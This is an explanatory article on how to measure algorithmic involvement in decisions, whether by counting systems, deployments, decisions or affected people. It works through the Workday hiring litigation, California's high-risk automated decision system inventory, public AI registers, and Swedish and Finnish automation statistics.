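# Counting systems, decisions or affected people to measure algorithmic involvement

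## What is being counted, and how the totals are related

Algorithmic involvement in decision-making is the use of a computed score, rule, ranking or recommendation in reaching a decision about someone, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Banks score loan applicants, employers sort job applications with software, welfare agencies use risk scores to select claims for review, and social media companies run filters that remove posts. People who try to measure how much of a society's decision-making works this way have mainly counted the systems in use, the decisions those systems process, or the people those decisions affect. The resulting totals can differ by a factor of a million or more, and the choice of unit can also change which parts of society appear to have the most algorithmic involvement.

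Which unit to use depends on what someone wants to know. An auditor who has to inspect every system needs to know how many there are. Someone staffing an appeals office needs the number of decisions, because each decision is a possible appeal. A legislator who wonders how many constituents a new right would protect needs the number of people. One of these counts can't serve as a rough estimate of another, because fifty systems might process ten thousand cases a year or ten billion.

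### One job application

Much of the confusion starts with the word "system". Registers, the structured and usually public lists of algorithmic systems that institutions report using, apply the word to a piece of software, to one office's use of it, or to the purpose it serves. Following a single job application helps to separate these meanings. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a US software vendor, for discrimination. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 positions at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and got none of them. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the software handles such an application.

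One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the employer's job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". That feature is one *model*, meaning a single piece of decision-making software, however many institutions use it. A vendor's product may contain several models. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings in which Workday said that two different companies had built the three features the plaintiffs challenge, using different training data. If so, a customer that has enabled all three is using three models under one subscription.

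A *deployment* is one institution's use of a model for one purpose, with its own settings and staff. An employer's use of Candidate Skills Match for its own vacancies is one deployment. A vendor's customer list is a poor guide to the number of deployments. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. By its count, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. These figures come from one side of a live dispute, but if they are right, most of those employers took applications through Workday's platform without using any of the three features.

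A *decision* is one determination about one case, which here means whether one application goes forward. The grade and the recruiter's rejection belong to the same decision, because the grade is an input to it. The decision counts as algorithmically involved whether the recruiter followed the grade or overruled it. Strictly, a grade that nobody looked at played no part in the decision. Workday says its customers are free to ignore features they have enabled, so a log of grades issued probably overstates the number of decisions in which a grade had any role. Workday also argues that employers make all these decisions. That may matter a great deal for liability, but it has little effect on the count, since the definition covers systems that advise as well as systems that decide.

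An *affected person* is someone about whom an institution made at least one algorithmically involved decision in a stated period, and each person counts once. Mobley counts as one affected person whether one of his applications went through a switched-on feature or all of them did, although in the second case there would be more than 100 decisions about him. An *exposure* is a single contact between a person and an algorithmic process, so an application that went through two features would be one decision and two exposures.

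The court defined the group that may join Mobley's age claim more narrowly than the full set of affected persons. A member must be 40 or over, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. This excludes applicants with a "strong" grade and those whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, which the judge compared to an employer sorting a spreadsheet. Both kinds of applicant are still affected persons because the software scored them or applied a rule to them. The judge left open whether every grade below "strong" amounts to the denial of a recommendation. Changing that cutoff would change the number of people in the group, perhaps by a lot, even if the software and the unit being counted stayed the same.

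### Stocks, flows and people

Models and deployments are stocks, counted on a given date, while decisions are a flow, counted over a period. Decision counts from separate periods can be added, so January's and February's counts sum to the total for the two months. Adding stock counts from different dates would count some tools twice, such as one that was running at the end of both 2025 and 2026. A stock count also needs a rule about which stages of a tool's life qualify. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) reports that only 49.5% of the register records it compared that stated a stage described systems in operation.

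A count of affected people needs a period, as a flow does, but it is harder to total because monthly counts do not add up to a yearly one. Someone who applies for work every month from January to December appears in twelve monthly counts but only once in the annual count.

Official statisticians have long faced this problem. NHS Digital, publishing figures on English hospital admissions for 2021-22, warned that its main tables do not count individual patients, because the same person may enter hospital several times or see several consultants. Counting patients requires a separate analysis of the records, which still gives only an estimate. EU law raises a related difficulty by requiring online platforms to publish their average monthly number of active users. WSGR Data Advisor (2023), a law-firm blog, explains that under the European Commission's guidance, someone who uses both the website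 and the app, or both a phone and a laptop, counts once. This prevents double counting within a month but does not give the number of different people over a year, which is at least as large as the number in the busiest month and usually larger.

With these distinctions in place the arithmetic is short. Suppose a country has *k* deployments, and that in one year deployment *i* processes *D*ᵢ decisions about a group of people *A*ᵢ. Total decisions are the plain sum:

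*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₖ

This holds as long as each decision belongs to one deployment. When an agency runs both a fraud score and an eligibility calculator on the same claim, adding the two logs counts one decision twice.

Total people, *P*, are the union of the groups, meaning everyone who is in at least one of them. For two groups, the union is the size of the first plus the size of the second, minus the number of people in both. With hundreds of groups nobody usually knows all the overlaps, but the total still has firm limits:

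largest single group ≤ *P* ≤ sum of all the groups

The total number of people affected is at least the size of the largest group, which is the total if everyone in the smaller groups also belongs to it. It is at most the sum of the group sizes, which is the total if no one belongs to more than one group. The total also cannot exceed the population from which the groups come, although the number of decisions can.

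When Workday opposed sending notice to potential members of Mobley's group, it told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through the software in the period at issue, and that notice might invite "hundreds of millions" of people to file claims. The judge called the estimate of people a rough one that ignored the limits on who could join. It is also larger than the relevant population. The United States has about 340 million residents, and roughly half are 40 or over, so a nationwide group of people that age cannot contain hundreds of millions. The 1.1 billion rejections are at least possible, because one person can be rejected many times.

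### An invented country

The following made-up figures cover one year in one country. Two hundred employers use the same hiring model, which processes 1,000,000 applications from 100,000 applicants. Fifty public agencies each run their own tool, and together these tools process 10,000 claims from 10,000 people. One social media platform runs one content filter, which removes 100 million posts by 2 million users. For now, nobody belongs to more than one group.

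| | Hiring model | Agency tools | Content filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 (2%) | 50 (96%) | 1 (2%) | 52 |
| Deployments | 200 (80%) | 50 (20%) | 1 (0.4%) | 251 |
| Decisions | 1,000,000 (1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) | 100,000,000 (99%) | 101,010,000 |
| Affected people | 100,000 (5%) | 10,000 (0.5%) | 2,000,000 (95%) | 2,110,000 |

Algorithmic decision-making in this country is almost entirely public administration if we count models, mainly hiring if we count deployments, and overwhelmingly content moderation if we count decisions or affected people. The agencies have 96% of the models but a negligible share of the decisions and affected people. All the figures in the table are correct. The hiring model's share rises from 2% to 80% between the first two rows only because one row counts the software once and the other counts it once per employer. People dispute this choice, and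 a concentration measure called the effective number is meant to soften its effect. No row measures how far human judgement still determines the outcomes.

The last two rows differ because one person can receive several decisions. In the example, the average applicant receives ten, the average claimant one, and the average user with a removed post fifty, so the hiring model's share rises from 1% of decisions to 5% of people. The filter still has the largest share in both rows.

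If all the applicants and claimants are also among the 2 million users whose posts the filter removed, the counts of models, deployments and decisions don't change. But the total of affected people falls from 2.11 million to 2 million, the size of the largest group, because the other 110,000 were already counted. The filter now reaches 100% of affected people, the hiring model 5% and the agency tools 0.5%, which adds up to 105.5%. When groups overlap, their shares of affected people total more than 100%, so a pie chart of them would be wrong.

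Overlap also affects how the total changes when a tool is withdrawn. If all fifty agencies scrapped their tools, humans alone would decide the claims of 10,000 people, but the national total of affected people would stay at 2 million. It would also stay the same if the employers gave up their software too. If only the platform switched off its filter, the total would drop to between 100,000 and 110,000, depending on how many claimants had also applied for jobs.

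The limits on a union can be very wide in practice, as the hiring model shows. Suppose each of the 100,000 applicants applied to ten employers, and each employer received 5,000 applications. Each employer's report of 5,000 applicants would be correct, but adding the 200 reports would give 1,000,000 people, ten times the true number. A researcher with no other data could conclude only that the true number was between 5,000 and 1,000,000.

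Narrowing that range requires matching people's records across employers. The vendor is the obvious party to do this, but it may not have the right to. Workday hosts applicants' confidential data but told the court that its customer contracts bar it from looking at that data. The judge pointed to an exception in the contracts for court orders. A vendor in this position can probably count decisions far more easily than it can count people.

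### Totals and shares

All the percentages so far give one kind of algorithmic involvement as a share of all algorithmic involvement. To measure how much of a society's decision-making involves algorithms, the denominator must also include the cases that humans handle alone.

Suppose that 2,000 employers in the invented country recruited that year, and that 250,000 people sent them 4 million applications. The hiring model was then used by 10% of employers, on 25% of applications and on 40% of applicants. The share of applicants is the highest because a person counts if the model was used on even one of their applications, and people who apply widely are likely to have at least one. "A tenth of employers" and "two-fifths of applicants" are both correct, though a newspaper could easily report them as rival estimates of the same thing.

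Totals and shares can also move in opposite directions. If the model handles 1.5 million applications the following year, up from 1 million, while all applications double from 4 million to 8 million, the model's total rises by half but its share falls from 25% to about 19%. Whether algorithmic involvement in hiring grew depends on whether a person means the total or the share.

The choice of denominator is contestable, most of all for the content filter. Suppose that users published 10 billion posts, and that human moderators removed 5 million that the filter had let through. The filter then made 95% of removals and removed about 1% of posts. But if every post passed through the filter before it appeared, a computed score was involved in 100% of posts, including the vast majority that stayed up. If leaving a post up also counts as a decision, the table should show 10 billion decisions instead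 of 100 million. Human decisions are often missing from the denominator because nobody records them, as when a manager skims a CV and throws it away.

### Who counts what

What people count tends to depend on their job. Those who keep registers count systems in some sense. For example, the US federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 "use cases", the purposes for which agencies report using AI, according to GovExec (2026). The fields listed in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the White House budget office's instructions for that inventory, don't include the number of decisions or people, so neither can be worked out from the entries.

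Administrators count decisions because they measure caseloads, backlogs and error rates by case. Some regulators also count decisions. The EU, for example, requires online platforms to file a record, called a statement of reasons, for each content-moderation decision.

Advocates for those affected count people. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim in Mobley's case by November 2026, and the court's rule for membership does not depend on how many applications each person sent.

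## The case for counting systems

Register keepers count systems because officials can act on them. An auditor can test a system, and its owner can switch it off, which changes how the institution handles every later case. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score, a tool that scored individuals for case management. The department had acknowledged in its federal inventory entry that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone, as Das, Vashistha and colleagues found in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026). The department could retire the tool with one decision, but tracing everyone who had already received a wrong score would take far longer and require going through the files.

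Registers are also most reliable at recording who owns a system. Das and Guha looked for 23 kinds of information in public-sector registers from around the world. Only the system's name and the organisation responsible for it had a place in every register, so someone worried by an entry can at least tell which organisation to contact.

Counting systems also suits auditors because their work grows with the number of systems. Testing a risk score for bias probably takes little more work if the score applies to 50,000 prisoners instead of 5,000, but two scores need two tests.

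A central office can compile the list by asking each agency what software it uses, without opening case files or collecting medical histories or benefit claims. Counting people, as the Workday case showed, can require personal records that even the company hosting them may have no right to read.

Agencies can also list a system before it has processed any cases. Counts of decisions and people stay at zero until the software goes live, and by then the agency has usually signed a contract and trained its staff. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) notes that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and others want agencies to register planned systems so that citizens can have a say early. The review also covers a study of Dutch registers by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who called them a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" and found that filling in an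 entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. An agency could get that benefit even if the public never read the register.

### From statute to published entry

California publishes enough about its procedure for readers to follow an entry from start to finish. Assembly Bill 302, which the governor signed in October 2023, requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department must also report to the legislature each year. That duty ends in January 2029, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*.

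The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) sets out the definition that largely determines which systems are counted. An automated decision system is a process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI. It must produce a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation, assist or replace a human's discretionary decision, and materially affect people. It is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, jobs, credit or health care. The law exempts spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases, and identity and access management tools. It also excludes the courts, the legislature and the University of California.

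The department then emails a survey to the agencies. Each agency's chief information officer, or equivalent, reviews the agency's software and decides which tools meet the definition. The department checks the answers for completeness and adds the tools that agencies confirm. An entry gives the system's name and status, the area of life it touches, the kind of people affected, the safeguards and the categories of data. It must also describe any decision the system can make or support, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

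At every step the count depends on an official recognising a tool as the sort of thing the law means.

### None one year, six the next

In the first round, the department surveyed 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system. According to Khari Johnson of CalMatters (*California Admits Using High-Risk AI*), this surprised people who followed the subject because there were prominent counterexamples. For example, the corrections department had reported using software to predict how people would behave after release.

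The second round, published in June 2026, covered 182 agencies and found six high-risk systems in use. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* also lists a tool being developed to check whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and one state university campus's abandoned trial of a chatbot for reviewing job applications.

| System in use | Agency | What the output is for | "Natural persons affected" |
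|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Assessing needs and recommending a rehabilitation plan | Incarcerated persons |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicting a new felony arrest; setting access to programmes and parole supervision | Incarcerated persons |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommending sanctions, and whether to end parole | Supervised persons |
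| Proctorio | State university | Flagging possible cheating in exams | Students |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | State university | Flagging coursework that AI may have written | Students |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorting unemployment claims by fraud risk | Unemployment insurance claimants |

At least two of California's six systems were more than a year old. Johnson reports that the corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, and the employment department has had its fraud tool since December 2020. Both departments had replied to the first survey, as had most of the state university's campuses.

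The statute was the same in the second round, and the main change was that the technology department started questioning agencies. Its staff met those that had reported something and asked whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the output materially affected anyone, and whether agency staff acted on it at once or used it as one part of a longer review. The department told the legislature that it had found more systems because of this more thorough evaluation.

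The meetings also led six agencies to withdraw a total of seven tools from the list. The California Science Center withdrew a camera system whose automated features it had disabled, much like the Workday customers that never turned on the screening tools. The agency responsible for health care access withdrew a funding portal, partly because the portal determined eligibility without machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics. An eligibility rule can be computed without any of these methods, so a register that uses California's definition will miss some algorithmic involvement however carefully agencies fill it in.

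Even the count of six depends on how the department grouped systems and agencies. The parole tracking system contains two separate instruments, one for responding to violations and one for reviewing discharge, and both use the static risk score, which has its own entry. The department counted the state university system as one agency in 2026 but canvassed 24 parts of it separately in the first survey. Under that earlier approach, each campus with Turnitin could have filed its own entry, and the state's total might have been several times larger.

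Switching a system off can also change less than its entry implies. State regulations require the static risk assessment, and the corrections department gives manual scoring by staff as the alternative to the software, so prisoners would still receive a score without it.

A commentary in CalMatters (2026) argued that regulation by transparency does not even let the public know what the government is doing. That criticism seems fair to the first inventory but is too harsh on the second, which describes each tool's purpose and safeguards and, for most tools, a way to contest the result. Some descriptions are frank. The Turnitin entry, for example, mentions research that found false positives, especially for students who are not native English speakers.

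### The fraud tool

The last row of the table represents a system used to stop payments on more than a million claims within weeks. In December 2020 the employment department hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million unemployment claims from earlier in the pandemic. The department and Pondera flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without first telling the claimants. To get their money, people had to prove their identity through another company, ID.me. More than half of the flagged claims, at least 600,000, were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser.

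Press accounts, including Johnson's, report that the system paused benefits for 600,000 Californians. It actually paused 1.1 million claims, of which the department later confirmed 600,000. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) later reported that more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims had to unfreeze their accounts after weeks of missed payments, so 600,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many eligible people temporarily lost money. The figure does not cover everyone behind the flagged claims. Some of the remaining claims were fraudulent, and one fraudster can file many claims. Others may have belonged to eligible workers who gave up.

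The analysts then advised the legislature to reject the proposed Thomson Reuters contracts because the tool had harmed several hundred thousand workers with legitimate claims. Their advice is a good argument for counting systems, because legislators can vote on a contract as a budget item but have no comparable way to vote on 1.1 million separate suspensions. Despite this advice, the 2026 inventory lists the tool as in use.

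Its entry does not show the scale of what happened. The field for "natural persons affected" reads "Claimants for Unemployment Insurance", and every other entry also names a kind of person without giving a number. The field for decisions describes what the tool helps to decide but not how often. A reader could not tell from the inventory alone whether the six systems affect thousands of people a year or millions.

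The employment department does publish some numbers, under a different law. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* reports that the Thomson Reuters tool prevented 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims between January and September 2024. It doesn't give the number of claims the tool screened, so the share it flagged is unknown. Over the same nine months, 1,152,943 claimants started an identity check with ID.me, and 72,707 of them were unsuccessful.

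The inventory lists neither ID.me nor Socure, the company the department chose to replace it, probably because identity and access management tools are exempt. If so, the number of claimants an exempt tool left unverified was about thirteen times the number of claims the listed tool stopped. Some of those claimants were presumably impostors, but a failed identity check can delay an eligible worker's benefits just as a fraud flag can.

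### Many lists, few matches

California is better documented than most cases, but it is probably not unusual. Das and Guha compiled 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and two multi-country collections. They searched for registers in June and July 2026, kept those that listed identifiable systems and had national or international coverage, and mapped their contents onto the paper's 23 kinds of information.

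The total of 8,368 is not a count of systems, because some registers list use cases or applications instead, and one tool can appear in more than one source. Das and Guha treat each row as a product of how its register was compiled, and write that registers should be understood "not as censuses".

Their most informative test compared two lists of the same country's systems. They generated 490 possible matches from names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, checked them by hand and accepted 81.

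| Country | National register | Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

Public Sector Tech Watch is the larger of the two international collections. Nearly three-quarters of its Norwegian records have a counterpart in Norway's own register, so good agreement is possible, but only about 5% of its Dutch records have one in the Dutch register. The two British lists are almost the same length but have only six confirmed entries in common. Combining them would give up to 262 records, nearly double the length of either list.

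Das and Guha warn that they may have missed genuine matches, because the lists differ in language, naming, timing and level of detail. Statisticians often estimate the size of a hidden population from two overlapping lists by multiplying their lengths and dividing by the number of matches, so missed matches inflate the estimate. For the Netherlands, this method gives about 28,000 systems, but it would give about 2,800 if the true number of matches were 90. The method also assumes that both lists are independent samples of the same things, which these are not, so they are almost no help in estimating how many systems the Dutch government has.

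### What stays off the list

Some gaps come from agencies that list nothing. Canada's first federal register, released in November 2025, contains 409 systems from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that about 86% of the systems are for the government's own employees. Only 21% use personal information, though another 24% don't specify their data. Many entries are tools for translating, searching or summarising documents, so 409 is not a count of systems that help to make decisions about people.

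Chinook, a tool that does help with such decisions, seems to be missing. Canada's immigration department uses it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and lawyers and researchers have argued about it for years. No entry has that name, so an applicant who looks up Chinook will find nothing. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department left it out or described it under another name.

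Germany has no comprehensive federal register. Its nearest equivalent is a voluntary platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), which opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications. By May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 that agencies were planning or had withdrawn. A second platform, which also covers research and industry, lists 1,305 AI projects. A German total could therefore be 115, 320 or 1,305. Peljto and colleagues judge that the federal platform mainly helps agencies share ideas with each other.

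The omissions may not be random. Peljto and colleagues cite research on the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which covered mostly uncontroversial municipal tools and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI will put systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section. If controversial tools are the most likely to be missing, a register understates the involvement that people most want to know about, even if it lists many chatbots.

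Definitions can have the same effect. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI list linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that don't count as AI. A logistic regression can produce a risk score as easily as a neural network, and the person who receives the score will not notice the difference.

### From 710 entries to 3,611

The US federal inventory is the easiest to misread as a trend. It had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. News coverage reported that federal AI uses had more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The consolidated files that Das and colleagues analysed show a rise of 69%, which is still large but does not reliably measure growth in AI use, because the entries did not mean the same thing each year.

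The White House budget office changed the inventory questionnaire from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2024 agencies had to indicate whether each entry was one of 19 common tasks for commercial AI products, such as summarising a long report. In 2025 each agency answered that question once for the whole agency, in a separate file. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot without describing individual uses. Some of the most widespread AI in the government therefore adds little or nothing to the inventory's count of 3,611, and this change probably makes the inventory understate growth.

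It is also hard to tell which entries are new. The 2024 file had no identifiers, 704 of the 2025 entries had none, and agencies often renamed entries. Das and colleagues had to link entries by title, description and office, checking doubtful pairs by hand. They matched 1,332 of the 2025 entries to one from 2024, leaving 2,279 with no known predecessor and 801 of the 2024 entries with no known successor. If each of those 801 continued as a single entry under another name, there were 1,478 new entries in 2025. If none continued, there were 2,279. The number would be lower than 1,478 if agencies had split old entries into several. A new entry may also describe an old tool reported for the first time, as in California. The inventory also lists some vendor products more than once, under different offices.

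Counts of the more consequential systems are also hard to compare across years because the labels changed. In 2024 agencies had to mark uses that affected people's rights or safety. In 2025 a single "high-impact" category replaced those labels. Of 272 linked uses that agencies had marked in 2024, 44 fell outside the new category. The Justice Department, for instance, described the outputs of a LexisNexis search product identically in both years but left it out of the new category. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which the rules let them do without explanation, and gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

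Two offices even disagreed about the same tool. The Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Das and Guha found that about 45% of the 2025 entries were for systems still in development, so the inventory is largely a list of plans. Federal use of AI almost certainly grew between 2023 and 2025, but the entries can't show by how much.

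### What better reporting could repair

Defenders of registers could reply that most of these problems come from poor record-keeping. Das and colleagues propose permanent identifiers for each federal use, links between entries that agencies rename, merge or split, a log of changes to the questions, and a stated reason whenever a use enters or leaves a high-risk category. Das and Guha suggest a shared set of core fields, including an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of use and the date of the last update.

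These repairs would fix much of the problem. Identifiers would show how many of the 2,279 unmatched federal entries were really new. A field for the stage of use, if everyone filled it in, would distinguish working systems from planned ones. In California, a few rounds of interviews corrected a false count of zero to six without any change in the law. Mandatory reporting would help too. In an OECD survey that Das and Guha cite, 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area, but only three kept mandatory lists of uses.

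Definitions are harder to fix, though a state can at least make them consistent. California could decide whether the parole system's two instruments count as one entry or two, and whether a university system files once or once per campus. Settling these questions would make the count comparable from year to year. But no single set of rules is uniquely correct, so two states with equally careful rules could report very different totals for the same software.

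Even with perfect reporting, each system would still count as one. If California had kept a perfect register since 2020, with a permanent identifier for the Thomson Reuters tool, it would have counted the tool as one system both at the end of 2020, when the state used it to suspend 1.1 million claims, and in 2024, when the tool stopped 5,526 claims in nine months. The register would correctly have recorded no change, although the number of claims suspended or stopped differed by a factor of about 200.

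An agency could improve the register by adding the missing figures to each entry. The employment department's fraud report shows that this is feasible, but also how easily the units get mixed up. Its text credits ID.me with preventing 7,028 fraudulent unemployment claims, while the table below lists the same 7,028 as individuals. But with those figures added, the register would measure involvement by the number of decisions or people rather than the number of entries.

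A list of systems would still have to come before any count of decisions or people. Nobody can ask an agency how many people its fraud tool flagged without knowing that the tool exists, and until June 2026 California officially said it had no such tool.

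## The case for counting decisions

The case for counting decisions starts from the fact that a loan officer and scoring software can both produce a yes or no on somebody's case. A register of systems lists each tool but not the staff who decide without one, so nobody can use it to work out what share of cases software settles. The shares of people affected by software and by staff can overlap, since the same person may have had one claim settled by a computer and another by a clerk. Each decision can go into exactly one group, provided that whoever is counting has a rule for sorting it.

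Counting decisions also shows when an agency uses an existing system more. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) automated its parental benefit process in January 2014. Software alone made 28% of the decisions that year and 56% in 2019, according to *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen). By March 2026, after a software update the year before, software alone decided about 74% of applications, according to the agency's report to the government, *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026). A register of systems would have had one entry for this process throughout.

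Counting decisions instead of processes also changes the national picture. Riksrevisionen found 112 automated processes at 13 Swedish agencies. Three of those agencies ran 46 of the processes, or 41%, but made 80% of the automated decisions. Agencies had automated 97 of the 112 processes since 2000, but the few that date from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s generally handle more decisions each, so a count of processes understates the role of older automation.

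### One loan, one decision or five

Counting decisions requires defining what one decision is, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a bank puts 1,000 loan applications through five steps. Software performs the first four and a loan officer performs the last.

| Step | Performed by | Applications reaching it | Refused at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity match | Software | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fraud check | Software | 950 | 50 |
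| Credit score | Software | 900 | 300 |
| Limit-setting | Software | 600 | 0 |
| Final approval | Loan officer | 600 | 60 |

The bank lends to 540 of its 1,000 applicants and refuses 460. If every step counts as a decision, software makes 3,450 of the bank's 4,050 decisions, or 85%. If each application counts as one decision, credited to the person or software that ends the case, software makes 400 of the 1,000 decisions, or 40%. If an application counts whenever a computed score or rule plays any part, the share is 100%, because every application goes through the identity match.

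Counting steps is the worst of these options. If the bank's engineers split the fraud check into three smaller checks and ran all 950 applications through each, the total would rise to 5,950 decisions and the software's share to 90%, but applicants would notice no difference. A bank could also lower the software's share by merging all four automated steps into one program.

So the better rule is one decision per application, which matches the definition of a decision as one determination about one case. Finnish Customs, which publishes its own figures, similarly defines an automated decision as one that "ends the processing of the matter" without a person checking or approving it. A step counts as a separate decision only if it separately changes someone's position. Setting the limit on a new loan is part of the offer, but cutting the limit on the same customer's credit card a year later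 is a new decision. A failed identity match that also locks the applicant's existing account would count as two decisions, one about the loan and one about the account.

This rule still leaves room for argument. Finnish Customs issues both release decisions and clearance decisions on import declarations, so one parcel can produce two decisions. Another country's customs office might combine them and report half as many decisions for the same parcels. This difference affects the automated share less than the total, as long as the office divides automated and manual cases into decisions in the same way.

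### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It works as a ban unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

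The share of decisions counted as solely automated depends on how "solely" is defined. Suppose the invented bank has its loan officer sign the 300 refusals that follow from low credit scores, without looking at anything else. If a signature is enough to make a decision human, the solely automated share drops from 40% to 10%, even though the same people still get the same letters. Only the refusals at the identity and fraud checks would still count.

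In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar arrangement. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A woman identified as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

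In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation met the second condition because it was automated. It met the third because, as the German court that referred the case had found, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

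The Court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling leaves a choice about how to count. Suppose the invented bank buys its credit scores from an outside company, and its officer signs the 300 low-score refusals as before.

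| Who decides | Automated decisions | All decisions | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bank, and a signature makes a decision human | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| The low score, in place of the officer who signs | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| The scoring company and the bank, separately | 1,000 | 1,900 | 53% |

The last row adds all 900 scores to the bank's 1,000 outcomes. That might suit a regulator who wants to know how many acts each company must answer for, but it is a poor way to measure how a society makes decisions, because every loan that involves an outside score counts twice while a loan that a human assesses alone counts once. The middle row seems best. It counts one decision per application and uses the Court's reasoning only to classify that decision.

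Under the ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. The same score is a decision when sent to a bank that almost always follows it, but probably isn't one when sent to a lender that hardly looks at it. The scoring company therefore can't count its decisions from its own records alone, because it would also need to know how often each lender refuses people with low scores. High scores are even harder to classify, since a good score may only move the application on to the next check.

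### What the authorities report

Riksrevisionen in Sweden and Customs in Finland have published counts of automated decisions, along with a total for comparison.

| | Year | All decisions | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Swedish agencies together | 2019 | 148 million | 82% |
| Swedish income tax | 2019 | 6.7 million | 90% |
| Swedish parental benefit | 2019 | 3.3 million | 56% |
| Swedish learner's permits for drivers | 2019 | 353,000 | 56% |
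| Finnish Customs | 2024 | 13.7 million | 98% |

The Swedish tax share also covers sole traders, whom the 6.7 million leaves out, but this is unlikely to matter much.

The Swedish auditors called a decision automated if no official took any part in it. They excluded decision support, where software prepares the material and an official decides. The Finnish definition is worded similarly but treats mixed cases differently. A Finnish customs official can assess the parts of a case that need judgement and then release it for the software to finish. Finnish Customs calls this automated decision-making, so its 98% probably includes some cases in which a person did the difficult part. Swedish staff can likewise fix whatever made the software stop and return the case for an automated decision. Such a case counts as automated if the definition requires only that software take the last step, but not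 if it requires that no official worked on the case.

Under the wider definition, which requires only a computed rule or score, the share of Swedish decisions that involved an algorithm rises to 93%. Of the 148 million decisions, 137 million went through processes that were at least partly automated, and software alone made 121 million of those. In the other 16 million, automatic checks had typically stopped the case and sent it to a member of staff, so a computed rule had helped determine how the agency handled it. The true share may be higher because the audit left out decision support.

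The audit also contains an error that shows how easily a count of systems can be mistaken for a count of decisions. The average share of automated decisions across the 112 processes was 69%, and the auditors concluded that staff decide just under a third of all cases. But by their own totals, staff decided 16 million of the 137 million cases, or about 12%. The 69% average must weight all processes equally, whatever their size, so it describes the typical process but is a poor guide to the typical case.

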